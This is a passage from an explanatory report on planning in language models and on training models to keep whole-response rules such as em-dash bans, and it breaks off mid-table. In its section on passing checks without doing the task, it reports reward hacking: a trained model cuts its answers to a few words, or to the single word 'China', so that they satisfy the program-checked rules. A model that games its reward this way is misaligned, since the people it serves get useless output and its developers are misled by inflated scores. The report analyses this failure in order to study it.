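- whether an answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

Several controls made the task harder. For the last four properties, each possible outcome had the same number of examples, so a probe gained nothing by always guessing the same one. Dong and colleagues excluded stories that named the animal in the first two words and responses that opened with the answer. They also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. Because a large probe might compute the answer itself, they varied the size of the probes. Small ones did about as well.

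The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks, even on new datasets, though they were less accurate there. For instruction-tuned models, the response lengths the probes predicted correlated strongly with the actual lengths. When Dong and colleagues asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, the estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because the prompt alone may be enough to make the correct prediction, as with the length probes in *LARFT*. For example, a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem will get a longer answer than one about the capital of France. The story task also covers little text, since the model only had to continue a story by one sentence.

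Dong and colleagues also probed at later points in the response. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end, which they interpret as a global plan followed by more local writing. A simpler explanation may be that the probes were trained on few examples from the middle of a response, because the additional training examples came from responses cut off a few tokens before the key word.

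They acknowledge that they didn't test whether the information influences the output. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the animal task. Their probe on Llama 3 8B scored 0.6 to 0.7, where guessing among the four animals would give about 0.25. They then replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one.

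The patch left the rest of the prompt untouched, so the model could still have chosen the animal from the story's first sentence. A plan might also be spread over several tokens. But the states that the probe reads don't determine the choice by themselves. The wording of the sentences didn't suggest a particular animal either. In one, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

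### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence for planning comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). Asked to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers trained a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the rhyme also changed, which is evidence of backward planning.

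The researchers could also inject a feature for an unrelated word, such as "green", but this affected the line's ending only when they did it at the line break before it. In a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either the transcoder missed some of these features, or the model doesn't always plan.

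Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, gave a different result on the same couplet. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) found no sign that it had chosen "habit" in advance. The features for that word began to matter only when the model was about to write it, which the paper calls improvisation.

**Steering 23 models.** Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, replaced the transcoder with a method simple enough to use on many models. They tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and ten families of rhymes. To move a model from rhyme A to rhyme B, they calculated

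steering vector = 1.5 · (average state for lines ending in B − average state for lines ending in A)

They added the vector to the hidden state of a single token, usually the last word of the first line. In nearly all the models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as it normally rhymed with the first line.

This result alone doesn't show that the model planned its rhyme, because a model that chose the rhyme at the last moment would also rhyme with the altered word. So Maar and colleagues also checked whether the rest of the second line led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, leaving, for example, "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model fill in the missing word with no indication that the text came from a poem.

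In every model, the new word fitted the original rhyme more often than it would by chance. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs. In one example from Gemma2 9B, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The effects were weaker in smaller models and stronger after instruction tuning.

Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen3 models, using transcoders for those with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On sentences like the one about the accountant, the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely, even in the middle-sized models that often got the article wrong. So some models prepare for a word before writing it, at least when it comes right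 after the article.

Couplets gave weaker results. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. As it neared the end of the second line, features that detect line endings made it retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

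They then tested whether the earlier words in the steered second line made its new rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines, and had the model finish each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often with both. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but those changes didn't help the model reach the rhyme.

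Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan forward but hardly plan backward. Even "plan forward" may overstate what they do, because a model that stores a sound and retrieves it near the end of the line is close to improvising. The researchers found a few exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the phrase "in the night". But when they amplified such features in ordinary stories, even the largest model wrote a coherent sentence adapted to the target word in only about 10% of cases.

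### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and patching on the same models, so their results show directly how often the two methods give different results. They tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe one token later, which suggests that models gather information about the rhyme at the line break.

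They then patched in the hidden states from a poem with a different rhyme, either at the line break or at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often the second line took the other poem's rhyme when they patched every layer.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
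| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Around its 30th layer, five attention heads copied the rhyme from the last word to the line break. The other models took the rhyme directly from the last word, even when a probe could read it at the line break. Each percentage comes from 100 samples but only five pairs of poems, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma-3 27B and the other models is too large for this uncertainty to matter. A separate steering experiment produced the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

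Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for Anthropic's result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main test, the model wrote the fourth line of a poem while Jacopin injected a feature for a particular word at the preceding line break. With one of the transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word, "around", was the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples.

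The intervention strongly affected the next word, but the effect did not last to the rhyme. The number of lines with the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but many of them repeated "around". When Jacopin left out lines in which the word had already appeared before the ending, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it.

Jacopin's features might have been the wrong ones, so a second test didn't use any. It used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Patching the line break from one poem into the other produced the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The test could have detected a true effect of 1.4%. Jacopin describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" in these models, which is a weaker claim than saying that they don't plan.

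### Why the rhyme studies disagree

The studies of open models mostly agree about the line break. Maar and colleagues also found that steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Given those results, it is unsurprising that Jacopin found no such effect in models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. The contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore reflects a real difference between models. Size can't be the only reason for it, because Llama-3 70B and Qwen3 32B don't use the line break either.

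A model may have a plan even if none is found at the line break. Jacopin's patching test left the state of the third line's last word unchanged, so the model could still get the rhyme from that word. The test rules out one place where a plan might be, but it doesn't show whether the model words the line to prepare for the rhyme.

Some of the disagreement comes from the tools. Jacopin's injected features had no effect at any earlier point in the prompt, including the last words of previous lines, where Ma and Rui's patches often changed the rhyme. Jacopin had selected features by the words they push the model to write, so they were suited to changing the next word. Ma and Rui's patches replaced everything represented at a token, including the sound of the word. Anthropic's researchers had worked backwards from a finished line to the features that produced it.

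Differences in how studies define and measure planning explain much of the remaining disagreement. Ma and Rui count a position as a planning site if changing it changes the rhyme, whether or not the words in between change. Nainani and colleagues use a stricter test, which a model can fail even if it passes Ma and Rui's. Suppressing a feature must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the target, and remove the target word altogether.

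The results conflict most on backward planning, which Maar and colleagues found in every model and Hanna and Ameisen hardly found at all. Both teams tested Qwen3 models, so a difference between model families can't be the main reason. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer while the model chose the last word, so the influence of the rhyme could have hidden a small effect of the wording. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so only the wording could indicate the rhyme. Their test is more sensitive, but it can detect a tendency too slight to matter much when the first line is present.

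Open models probably keep the rhyme available at the end of the first line and retrieve it when needed, and it slightly influences the words leading up to the rhyming word. There is much stronger evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku selects a particular word in advance and builds a line around it, but this evidence comes from a small number of poems, and outside researchers can't examine the model. None of these studies tested a leading model from 2026, so they don't show how well current models plan.

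### How far ahead the signals reach

Outside poetry, information about future tokens fades quickly with distance. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict upcoming tokens in general text. Eight tokens ahead, the probes were no better than guesses based on how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyme word was also about eight tokens past the line break, but the probes predicted it far better. So models carry information that far ahead when the task requires it, but not routinely.

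Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured how this changes with distance. They trained small models, about the size of the smallest GPT-3, on an invented grammar and on finding paths through graphs. They compressed all the hidden states from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, a, and the state from which the model chooses a later token into another, b. The mutual information between the two is

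I = Σ p(a, b) · ln( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

with the sum taken over all pairs of codes. It is zero if knowing one code says nothing about the other, and it grows as one becomes a better guide to the other.

The measure dropped to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token for the invented grammar, but stayed high for paths. On short paths, the prompt's states even contained more information about the second step than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. Training models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

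Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Like a probe, it shows correlation but doesn't establish causation. A strong signal also doesn't guarantee a good plan. On longer paths, the next-token model found a correct route only 60% of the time, although each graph contained two correct routes and one decoy.

Nainani and colleagues found causal evidence of planning over a similar distance in short programming tasks. In one, Gemma-2-2B had to sort a list by the second item in each entry. A feature for the "1" that identifies that item influenced the model when it wrote a comma eight tokens earlier. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. At other points in these tasks, the same model wrote without planning ahead. The base model also planned, but less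 effectively, so instruction tuning seems to have improved an ability that pretraining produced.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning might develop late because, in teacher forcing, the training text always supplies the correct "an", so a model can learn to predict "accountant" without preparing for it. They also suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own text may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own earlier words. This suggestion fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about shortcuts, but none of these experiments tested it.

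### From one rhyme to 1,200 words

These experiments show that a model trained on next-token prediction can prepare for a later word. They provide very little evidence about whether it plans a whole briefing, which is about 200 times as long as the distance to a rhyme. A rhyme is also unusually easy to plan, because the word's approximate position is predictable, only a limited number of words will fit, and the line above contains the sound to match.

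Most open models handle rhymes in a way that suggests how a model could write a long text without a long plan. They look back at the word that determines the rhyme instead of storing the rhyme at the line break. A model writing the briefing can likewise look back at the rules in the request, the question in the first sentence and the headings so far. A coherent briefing therefore doesn't prove that the model had a hidden plan, and a model may break a rule for some reason other than not having planned.

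A model can avoid dashes and keep each sentence neutral without planning beyond the current sentence. Balance across the text is harder because the model has to leave room for arguments it hasn't presented yet, but it can also add a side that is missing from the text so far.

The two counting rules mainly require a running total. If the first two of four sections take 700 words, the other two should have 200 to 300 words each. That calculation depends on how much the model has written and how many sections remain, but not on what those sections will cover. Dividing the subject sensibly into four does require some information about the later sections, because the right scope for the first depends on what the other three will cover.

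The ending requires foresight only in the choice of the opening question. A plan would therefore help most with choosing that question and dividing the text into sections, which the model does near the start. It can make both decisions in an outline before it starts writing the text, rather than in its hidden states, and the office can read and correct the outline.

Patching could test whether a model plans the ending internally. Researchers would give an open-weight model two requests that differ only in one fact, which changes the answer to the opening question from yes to no. Both briefings would start with the same sentence. The researchers would replace the hidden states at the end of that sentence in one briefing with those from the other, then let the model continue. If the final answer changed and the sections before it supported the new answer, the model would have stored a plan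 in those hidden states. If nothing changed, the model might work out the answer later from the request, or store its plan elsewhere.

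## Training models to keep rules over whole responses

Later training can make a large difference to how well a model follows whole-response rules, as the two GLM models in LIFT-Bench show. Whether it helps depends largely on what it rewards. For example, a briefing that keeps four of the office's five rules but contains one em dash may count as a correct example, as slightly better or worse than another briefing, or as a complete failure, depending on the training method.

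### What a single em dash costs

In instruction tuning, the loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token in the example. Suppose the examples are clean briefings and the model has a 1% chance of using a dash in each sentence. If it learned never to use one, its loss on a clean briefing would fall by about

60 · (−ln 0.99) ≈ 0.6

If the average loss is 1 per token, the total for the briefing is 1,600, so the improvement is less than 0.04% of that. But the same 1% chance of a dash puts at least one in 45% of the briefings the model writes. Instruction tuning does make dashes less likely, but this is a tiny part of what the model learns from the examples.

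Instruction tuning on examples that contain dashes makes a model more likely to use dashes, because the method treats every example as correct. Developers can remove these examples with a text search before training.

Preference training depends on whether the dash changes anyone's choice. A common model of such choices gives each response a quality score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

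If two briefings are equal except for a dash that lowers one's score by 0.2, the one without the dash wins only 55% of the time. Real briefings also differ in content and wording, which usually matter more to the person comparing them. When the briefing with the dash wins, training makes that whole briefing more likely, including the dash.

If a briefing must not contain dashes, a program can check the whole response and give it a reward of zero if it finds one, however good the rest is. The reward then matches the standard of an office that rejects every briefing with a dash.

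### What instruction tuning has to change

*The Unlocking Spell* (2023), by Bill Yuchen Lin and others, found that instruction tuning leaves about 78% of token choices unchanged. About 92% of the instruction-following model's tokens were among the pretrained model's top three choices. At those rates, a 1,600-token briefing would contain about 350 tokens that weren't the pretrained model's first choice, including about 130 outside its top three.

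The remaining changes may still be hard to learn despite these figures. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* gives the example of a strong chess engine that agrees with a weak one on 95% of moves. The other 5% may be what makes it strong, and those moves are the hard ones to find.

The general habit of answering requests, however, is easy to bring out. Hewitt's team fine-tuned models on a single kind of text, such as poems, recipes or solutions to school mathematics problems. In most cases, the models then followed general instructions much better than the pretrained models did, though training on chess games didn't have this effect. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, the mathematics model wrote a fairly normal one.

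The form of the training examples therefore didn't carry over to a different kind of request. This helps a user who wants a recipe, but it could be a problem for a developer who wants to remove a habit, because training a model on news reports without dashes may not stop it from using dashes in emails.

The team also got a pretrained model to follow instructions without training it at all. They multiplied its token probabilities by those of a small program with three rules:

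1. Raise the score of the end-of-text token gradually over the first 250 tokens.
2. Lower the scores of a few tokens, such as "I" and "should".
3. Lower the score of every word already used.

With this program, Llama-2 7B beat an instruction-tuned version of itself in about 24% of comparisons. None of the program's three rules depends on the user's request. By the 250th token, the bonus for ending the text is 15, which multiplies the probability of stopping by about three million before rescaling. With the program, the model could hardly ever write a 1,600-token briefing, even when asked for one. A model can thus do fairly well in comparisons of general helpfulness and still be unable to keep a length rule.

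### Rewarding responses that pass a check

For reinforcement learning with program checks, Goldstein and colleagues used a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For the briefing, it would work like this:

1. Give the model the office's request and have it write eight briefings.
2. Run the checks on each briefing and turn the results into a reward.
3. Calculate each briefing's credit:

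credit = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

4. Make the tokens of briefings with positive credit more likely and those of briefings with negative credit less likely.
5. Repeat with other requests and the updated model.

Suppose the reward is 1 if a briefing follows every rule and 0 otherwise, and two of the eight briefings pass. Those two each get a credit of about 1.73, and the other six each get about −0.58. Every token in a briefing gets the same credit as the briefing.

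If all eight briefings pass or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. All eight fail in 92% of groups when the model keeps all the rules 1% of the time, and all eight pass in 66% of groups when it keeps them 95% of the time. The model therefore learns most from an all-or-nothing reward when it succeeds fairly often but not nearly always.

Rewarding the share of rules kept avoids some of these empty groups, because a briefing that breaks one rule then scores higher than one that breaks three. But a single dash then lowers the reward by only a fifth. The length reward in *LARFT* is a similar compromise, since it gives credit for getting close to the target.

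### Passing the check without doing the task

Neither of these rewards measures whether the briefing is useful. Pyatkin and colleagues had this problem with IFTrain, their training set of rules checked by programs. When a response passed its checks, they raised or lowered its reward based on a separate reward model's assessment of its general quality.

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, apparently without this correction. Their reward was 1 if a response kept every rule and 1/256 if it didn't. After 180 training steps, the reward had reached its maximum, but the median length of responses to test prompts had fallen from 114 words to 28.5. After 390 steps, it was 18 words.

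One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–12 revolution in which no word appeared more than four times. The model answered with the single word "China", which kept the rule and earned the full reward. Another prompt posed a counting problem and required quotation marks nested three levels deep. The response was a long string of numbers in nested quotation marks, with no solution.

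A rule that applies to every sentence is easier to keep in a short response. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a dash, a 60-sentence briefing has no dashes 55% of the time, and a ten-sentence briefing 90% of the time. Rewarding a model for following the rule therefore also favours short responses, unless the request sets a minimum length. Even then, the model could reach the minimum with filler.

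LIFT-Train, the training set that Goldstein and colleagues built alongside LIFT-Bench, has 34,258 document-drafting tasks. Its reward is the benchmark's score, which covers required content as well as format. With this reward, the median response from the same Qwen model stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. In the IFTrain run, 38% of responses after 390 steps scored at least 0.8 with fewer than 30 words, while in the LIFT-Train run none did.

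Goldstein and colleagues attribute the difference to the content requirements. The type of task could also explain some of it, since a request for a document usually calls for a longer response than a chat question. They partly tested this by training on LIFT tasks without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, and the responses didn't shrink either. However, those tasks still asked for documents on Wikipedia topics.

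Their formula suggests that a response with no real content could earn roughly half the reward on an outlined task by meeting the program-checked rules and following the outline, although they write that perfect formatting alone would earn almost nothing. Program-checked rules and judged requirements share 90% of the score on these tasks, and a typical task has similar numbers of each. The method can still work, because GRPO favours the highest-scoring responses in each group, and a response with the required content scores higher than one without it.

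The choice of formula matters for the briefing too. Suppose the office adds five questions about content, such as whether the briefing explains the main costs, and trains a model with one of three rewards:

| Briefing | All five rules kept | Average of all ten checks | Share of rules kept × share of content questions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, no dash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Useful, one dash | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
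| Filler that keeps all five rules | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reward measures only whether a response follows the rules, filler that follows them all scores higher than a useful briefing with one forbidden dash. Multiplying that score by a score for usefulness reduces the filler's reward to zero, while the dash still noticeably lowers the briefing's reward.

### How far the training carries over

Goldstein and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B on five benchmarks after 180 steps of training on each dataset.

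| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench (English) | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each dataset mainly improved scores on the benchmarks it resembles. The model that gained 16 points on IFBench often gave very short or useless answers, so a higher score on a program-checked benchmark doesn't show that a model has become more useful.

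AdvancedIF and ComplexBench use judges, and neither closely resembles either dataset. Goldstein and colleagues interpret the small drops in scores after training on IFTrain as a sign of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the intended task. The shrinking answers are much better evidence of this, because changes of one or two points could easily be chance, even with AdvancedIF's 1,645 prompts. By the same standard, LIFT-Train didn't clearly improve instruction following outside its own benchmark.

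The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench may also overstate the improvement, because the same scoring function produced both the reward and the final score, and LIFT-Bench's judge is lenient. Some of the gain may come from text that satisfies the judge but wouldn't satisfy a person.

In a second experiment, Qwen3 32B scored 0.69 on section rules and 0.60 on whole-response rules before training. Training on a mixture of both raised the scores to 0.92 and 0.90, which narrowed the gap from 0.09 to 0.02.

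Training on either section rules or whole-response rules improved adherence to the other kind, but training on a mixture of both worked best. Training on section rules alone raised the whole-response score to 0.81, about 70% of the gain from the mixture. Training on whole-response rules alone raised the section score to 0.80, a little under half of the gain from the mixture. Ordering the tasks from easy to hard made no difference.

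The trained model scored 0.90 on whole-response rules, higher than any of the 17 models in the original comparison. Those models hadn't trained on tasks from the benchmark's own generator, so ranking them together isn't fair. But the result suggests that a 32-billion-parameter model can learn to keep LIFT-Bench's whole-response rules nearly as well as its section rules, without a change in architecture.

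Reinforcement learning with program checks may not improve every kind of adherence. In Camassa and Shiller's experiments, it didn't make OLMo 3.1 32B better at following an instruction that conflicted with a pattern in its history. A developer who wants a model to return to a rule against dashes after breaking it early in a response may have to include responses with such early dashes in training.

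### Rubrics as rewards

For rules like neutral tone, developers can replace the program check with a rubric, a list of criteria written for a particular request. A judge model checks the response against each criterion, and the results determine the reward.

AdvancedIF (He et al., 2026) is both a benchmark and a training method of this kind. According to Goldstein and colleagues, experts wrote six to ten criteria per prompt on average. For training, one model generates rubrics for new prompts, and another, fine-tuned on human labels, checks responses against them. ComplexConstraints, a similar project, uses 10 to 40 expert-written criteria per prompt. Both projects found that rubric rewards improved results on other instruction-following benchmarks. Neither has released its training data, which makes the gains hard to reproduce.

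A lenient judge weakens this kind of training, but random leniency does less harm than consistently missing the same kind of violation. If a judge passes every neutral briefing and a random half of the slanted ones, neutral briefings still receive twice the reward on average, so training still favours them. But if the judge never notices slant through omission, a briefing that leaves out one side's argument receives the full reward. It may even receive more than a balanced one, because leaving out an argument makes it easier to meet the word limit.

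The office's four questions about tone would make a reasonable rubric if the judge also received the source material. Training makes the faults that the judge misses more common, so a judge that was accurate enough before training may no longer be accurate enough later. Developers would therefore need to keep checking a sample of highly rewarded briefings by hand.

### When training rewards only the answer

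Training can also make a model worse at keeping rules. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same base. The reasoning models did clearly worse on IFEval and FollowBench.

The researchers then built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 prompts that each combine a mathematics problem with one to three program-checked rules. A typical rule bans commas, limits the answer to 500 words or requires a particular closing phrase. They tested 23 reasoning models:

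| Model | Responses that kept every rule | Correct answers without rules | Correct answers with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 22.1% | 59.8% | 36.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |

Qwen3 14B came first, so the best result was barely above half. Adding rules also lowered mathematical accuracy in 21 of the 23 models.

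In Fu and colleagues' full results, models that solved more problems when given no rules also tended to follow more rules, with a correlation of about 0.77. Fu and colleagues describe a trade-off between reasoning ability and obedience, but these results don't show one across models. If there is a trade-off, it is between versions of the same model, as in the comparison on IFEval and FollowBench.

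One proposed explanation is that long reasoning puts more text between the rules and the answer. Limiting the length of the reasoning improved adherence, which supports this explanation, but it also made the answers less accurate. The reward could also be a cause. If training checks only the final number, a correct solution with a forbidden comma gets the same reward as one without, so nothing in that stage reinforces following the rules.

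Models that put their reasoning and answer in a single text, without markers to separate them, generally kept fewer rules than others of similar size. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because the boundary between reasoning and answer becomes blurred. Without markers, the program may also check the reasoning along with the answer, which would give the model far more text in which to break a rule.

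In the newer ComplexIF tests, Qwen3.5 27B kept rules much better with reasoning on than off. But that comparison used one model in two modes, so it doesn't show whether training for reasoning still weakens adherence. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the comparison by Fu and colleagues with pairs of 2026 models that share a base model and differ only in later training.

### How the em dash disappeared

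A model might leave out em dashes because the user banned them or because its training has made them rare in all its writing. The recent decline in em dashes is mostly evidence that training has changed models' default style.

To measure defaults, the digital marketing agency Graphite compared 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with articles by nine models on the same topics (Druck, 2026, *AI Tells*). An October update added Claude Opus 5.5 (Graphite, 2026, *AI Tells*). Every model received the same prompt. The prompt included no instruction to avoid known signs of AI writing (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*).

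Chinese technology news sites report two other counts. According to IT之家's *AI写作特征减少* (2026), the model-comparison site Arena counted dashes in chat replies from August and September 2026. 爱范儿's *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026) reports a count by Artificial Analysis, which gave models 900 English questions with no system prompt.

| Measured by | Models compared | Dashes before | Dashes after | Fall |
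|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 2.92 per 1,000 words | 0.015 per 1,000 words | 99% |
| Arena | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 15.2 per 1,000 words | 0.8 per 1,000 words | 95% |
| Artificial Analysis | Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 6.4 per response | About 1 in 20 responses | 99% |

Fable 5.2's responses were also 43% shorter, but this explains very little of the fall. Measured per word, the drop is still almost 99%.

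Graphite's and Arena's percentages for Opus 5.5 are similar, but the remaining dash rates are very different. If dashes occur independently, about 98% of 1,200-word briefings would contain none at Graphite's rate, even without a ban, compared with only about 38% at Arena's. Arena's users ask for many kinds of text, and the two organisations may count dashes differently, which could explain some of the difference. An office that wants no dashes should therefore still include the ban and run the text search.

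Graphite also searched for words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as human writers do. It found 2,548 in Opus 5.5, only 4% fewer than the 2,666 in Opus 5. Some habits faded and others grew. Opus 5 used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5, while Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5.

By some measures, the style as a whole moved closer to human writing. Graphite had Claude Opus 5 rate how much articles relied on metaphor and flourish instead of direct statements. The average rating fell from 16.75 for Opus 5's articles to 10.57 for Opus 5.5's, compared with 6.65 for the human articles. But in Artificial Analysis's comparison on natural expression, a different model, Fable 5.2, had only an estimated 25% chance of beating Fable 5.1.

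Anthropic hasn't explained the fall in dashes, according to 爱范儿. In an interview with Franzen, Graphite's Gregory Druck guessed that developers test for well-known habits and try to remove them. That would fit the pattern, because developers can easily count dashes with code and add the count to a reward, while finding thousands of less obvious habits takes a large comparison with human writing.

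Training can spread a habit that nobody intended. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces part of the habit to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where such metaphors earned unusually high rewards.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so it mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. Developers who reward a style in one setting therefore risk changing the model's writing in others.

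In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users banned them in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. The announcement followed the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) described the Instant version of that model as better at following instructions.

heise online's *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI confirmed the improvement applied only when users gave the explicit instruction. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* makes the same distinction and notes that some users still got dashes despite the ban. OpenAI's default has since changed as well. In Graphite's articles, GPT-6 Astra used dashes 95% less often than GPT-5.

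To measure how well a model follows a ban on dashes, the office has to compare the model's writing with and without the ban. In Freeburg's essays, the ban removed about two-thirds of GPT-4.1's dashes, which is a clear effect but not enough to keep a briefing free of them.

This comparison no longer works well for a model that rarely uses dashes. If Opus 5.5 writes a briefing without dashes, it may have followed the ban or just written in its usual style. The office could instead ban a phrase the model uses often. Opus 5.5 writes "this matters" at 116 times the human rate, so the office could ban that phrase if it appears regularly in briefings written without a ban. The office could also ask for one em dash in every section, which would test whether the model can follow an instruction that goes against its new default.

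## Improving adherence without retraining

People who can't retrain a model can still reword their request, change how the model generates text, or check each draft and have the model fix it. Rewording takes almost no extra work and works with any model. Changing how the model generates text, for example by steering attention or blocking tokens, requires access that many commercial services don't fully provide. Checking and revising also works with any model, but the model has to write more text.

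### Wording and arranging the request

The request should name exactly what it bans. Freeburg compared a general ban on markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, with the same ban plus "Do not use em dashes." The general ban cut DeepSeek V3's em dashes from 8.66 to 4.75 per 1,000 words, and adding the specific ban cut them to 1.57. The request should also name double hyphens and en dashes, because the model may switch to those.

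Some rules compete. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes adding a sentence that reconciles rules a model treats as contradictory. If the rules are "be concise" and "provide detailed explanations", the added sentence might ask for key information in precise language with all the necessary details. In the briefing, the word limit competes with the need to present both sides, so the office could ask for each side's main argument in two or three sentences.

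The position of a rule in the prompt may matter less than users expect. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) used 1,650 sessions to test whether the layout of such files affects adherence. The instruction was to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". As with the dash ban, the agent can break this rule separately in each unit of the text. Without the instruction, the agent never wrote the comment.

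| What varied | Range tested | Functions with the comment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the instruction file | 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position in a 250-line file | Line 2 to line 250 | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of instruction files | One, two or four | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| Contradictory instruction in another file | Absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. The evidence that length and contradictions made no difference is fairly strong, but the study could have missed an effect of up to about six points from position or the number of files.

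Compliance changed much more over the course of a session. With each additional function, the odds of including the comment (the ratio of functions with it to functions without it) fell by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that started at 80% compliance would be at about 64% by its 15th function. But the decline varied a lot between tasks, and one task showed no overall decline. In another task, building an analytics dashboard, compliance in one type of file was 98% for the first three functions, 66% for the next twelve and 14% after that.

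The agent omitted the comment at least once in about two-thirds of the sessions, and in at least half of those it first did so by the fourth function. After its first omission, it still included the comment 55% of the time. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and didn't test its cause. The instruction may have lost influence, or the agent may have copied its own earlier functions. Even so, this is better evidence of drift in recent models than the position curves from 2023 and 2024.

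McMillan recommends software that repeats the rule during a session, but didn't test it. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2026) tested repetition in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, using five-turn conversations with two eight-billion-parameter models. Accuracy fell by about 20% over the conversation when the instructions appeared only at the start, and by about 5% when they appeared at every turn.

The order of instructions matters when they describe a sequence of steps. In *RIFT*, Jaffe, Reicin and Choi (2026) put between 10 and 300 quiz questions in a prompt and told the model which question to answer next. In one version the model answered the questions in the order listed, and in the other it had to jump around the list.

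| Model | One question per prompt | In listed order | Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
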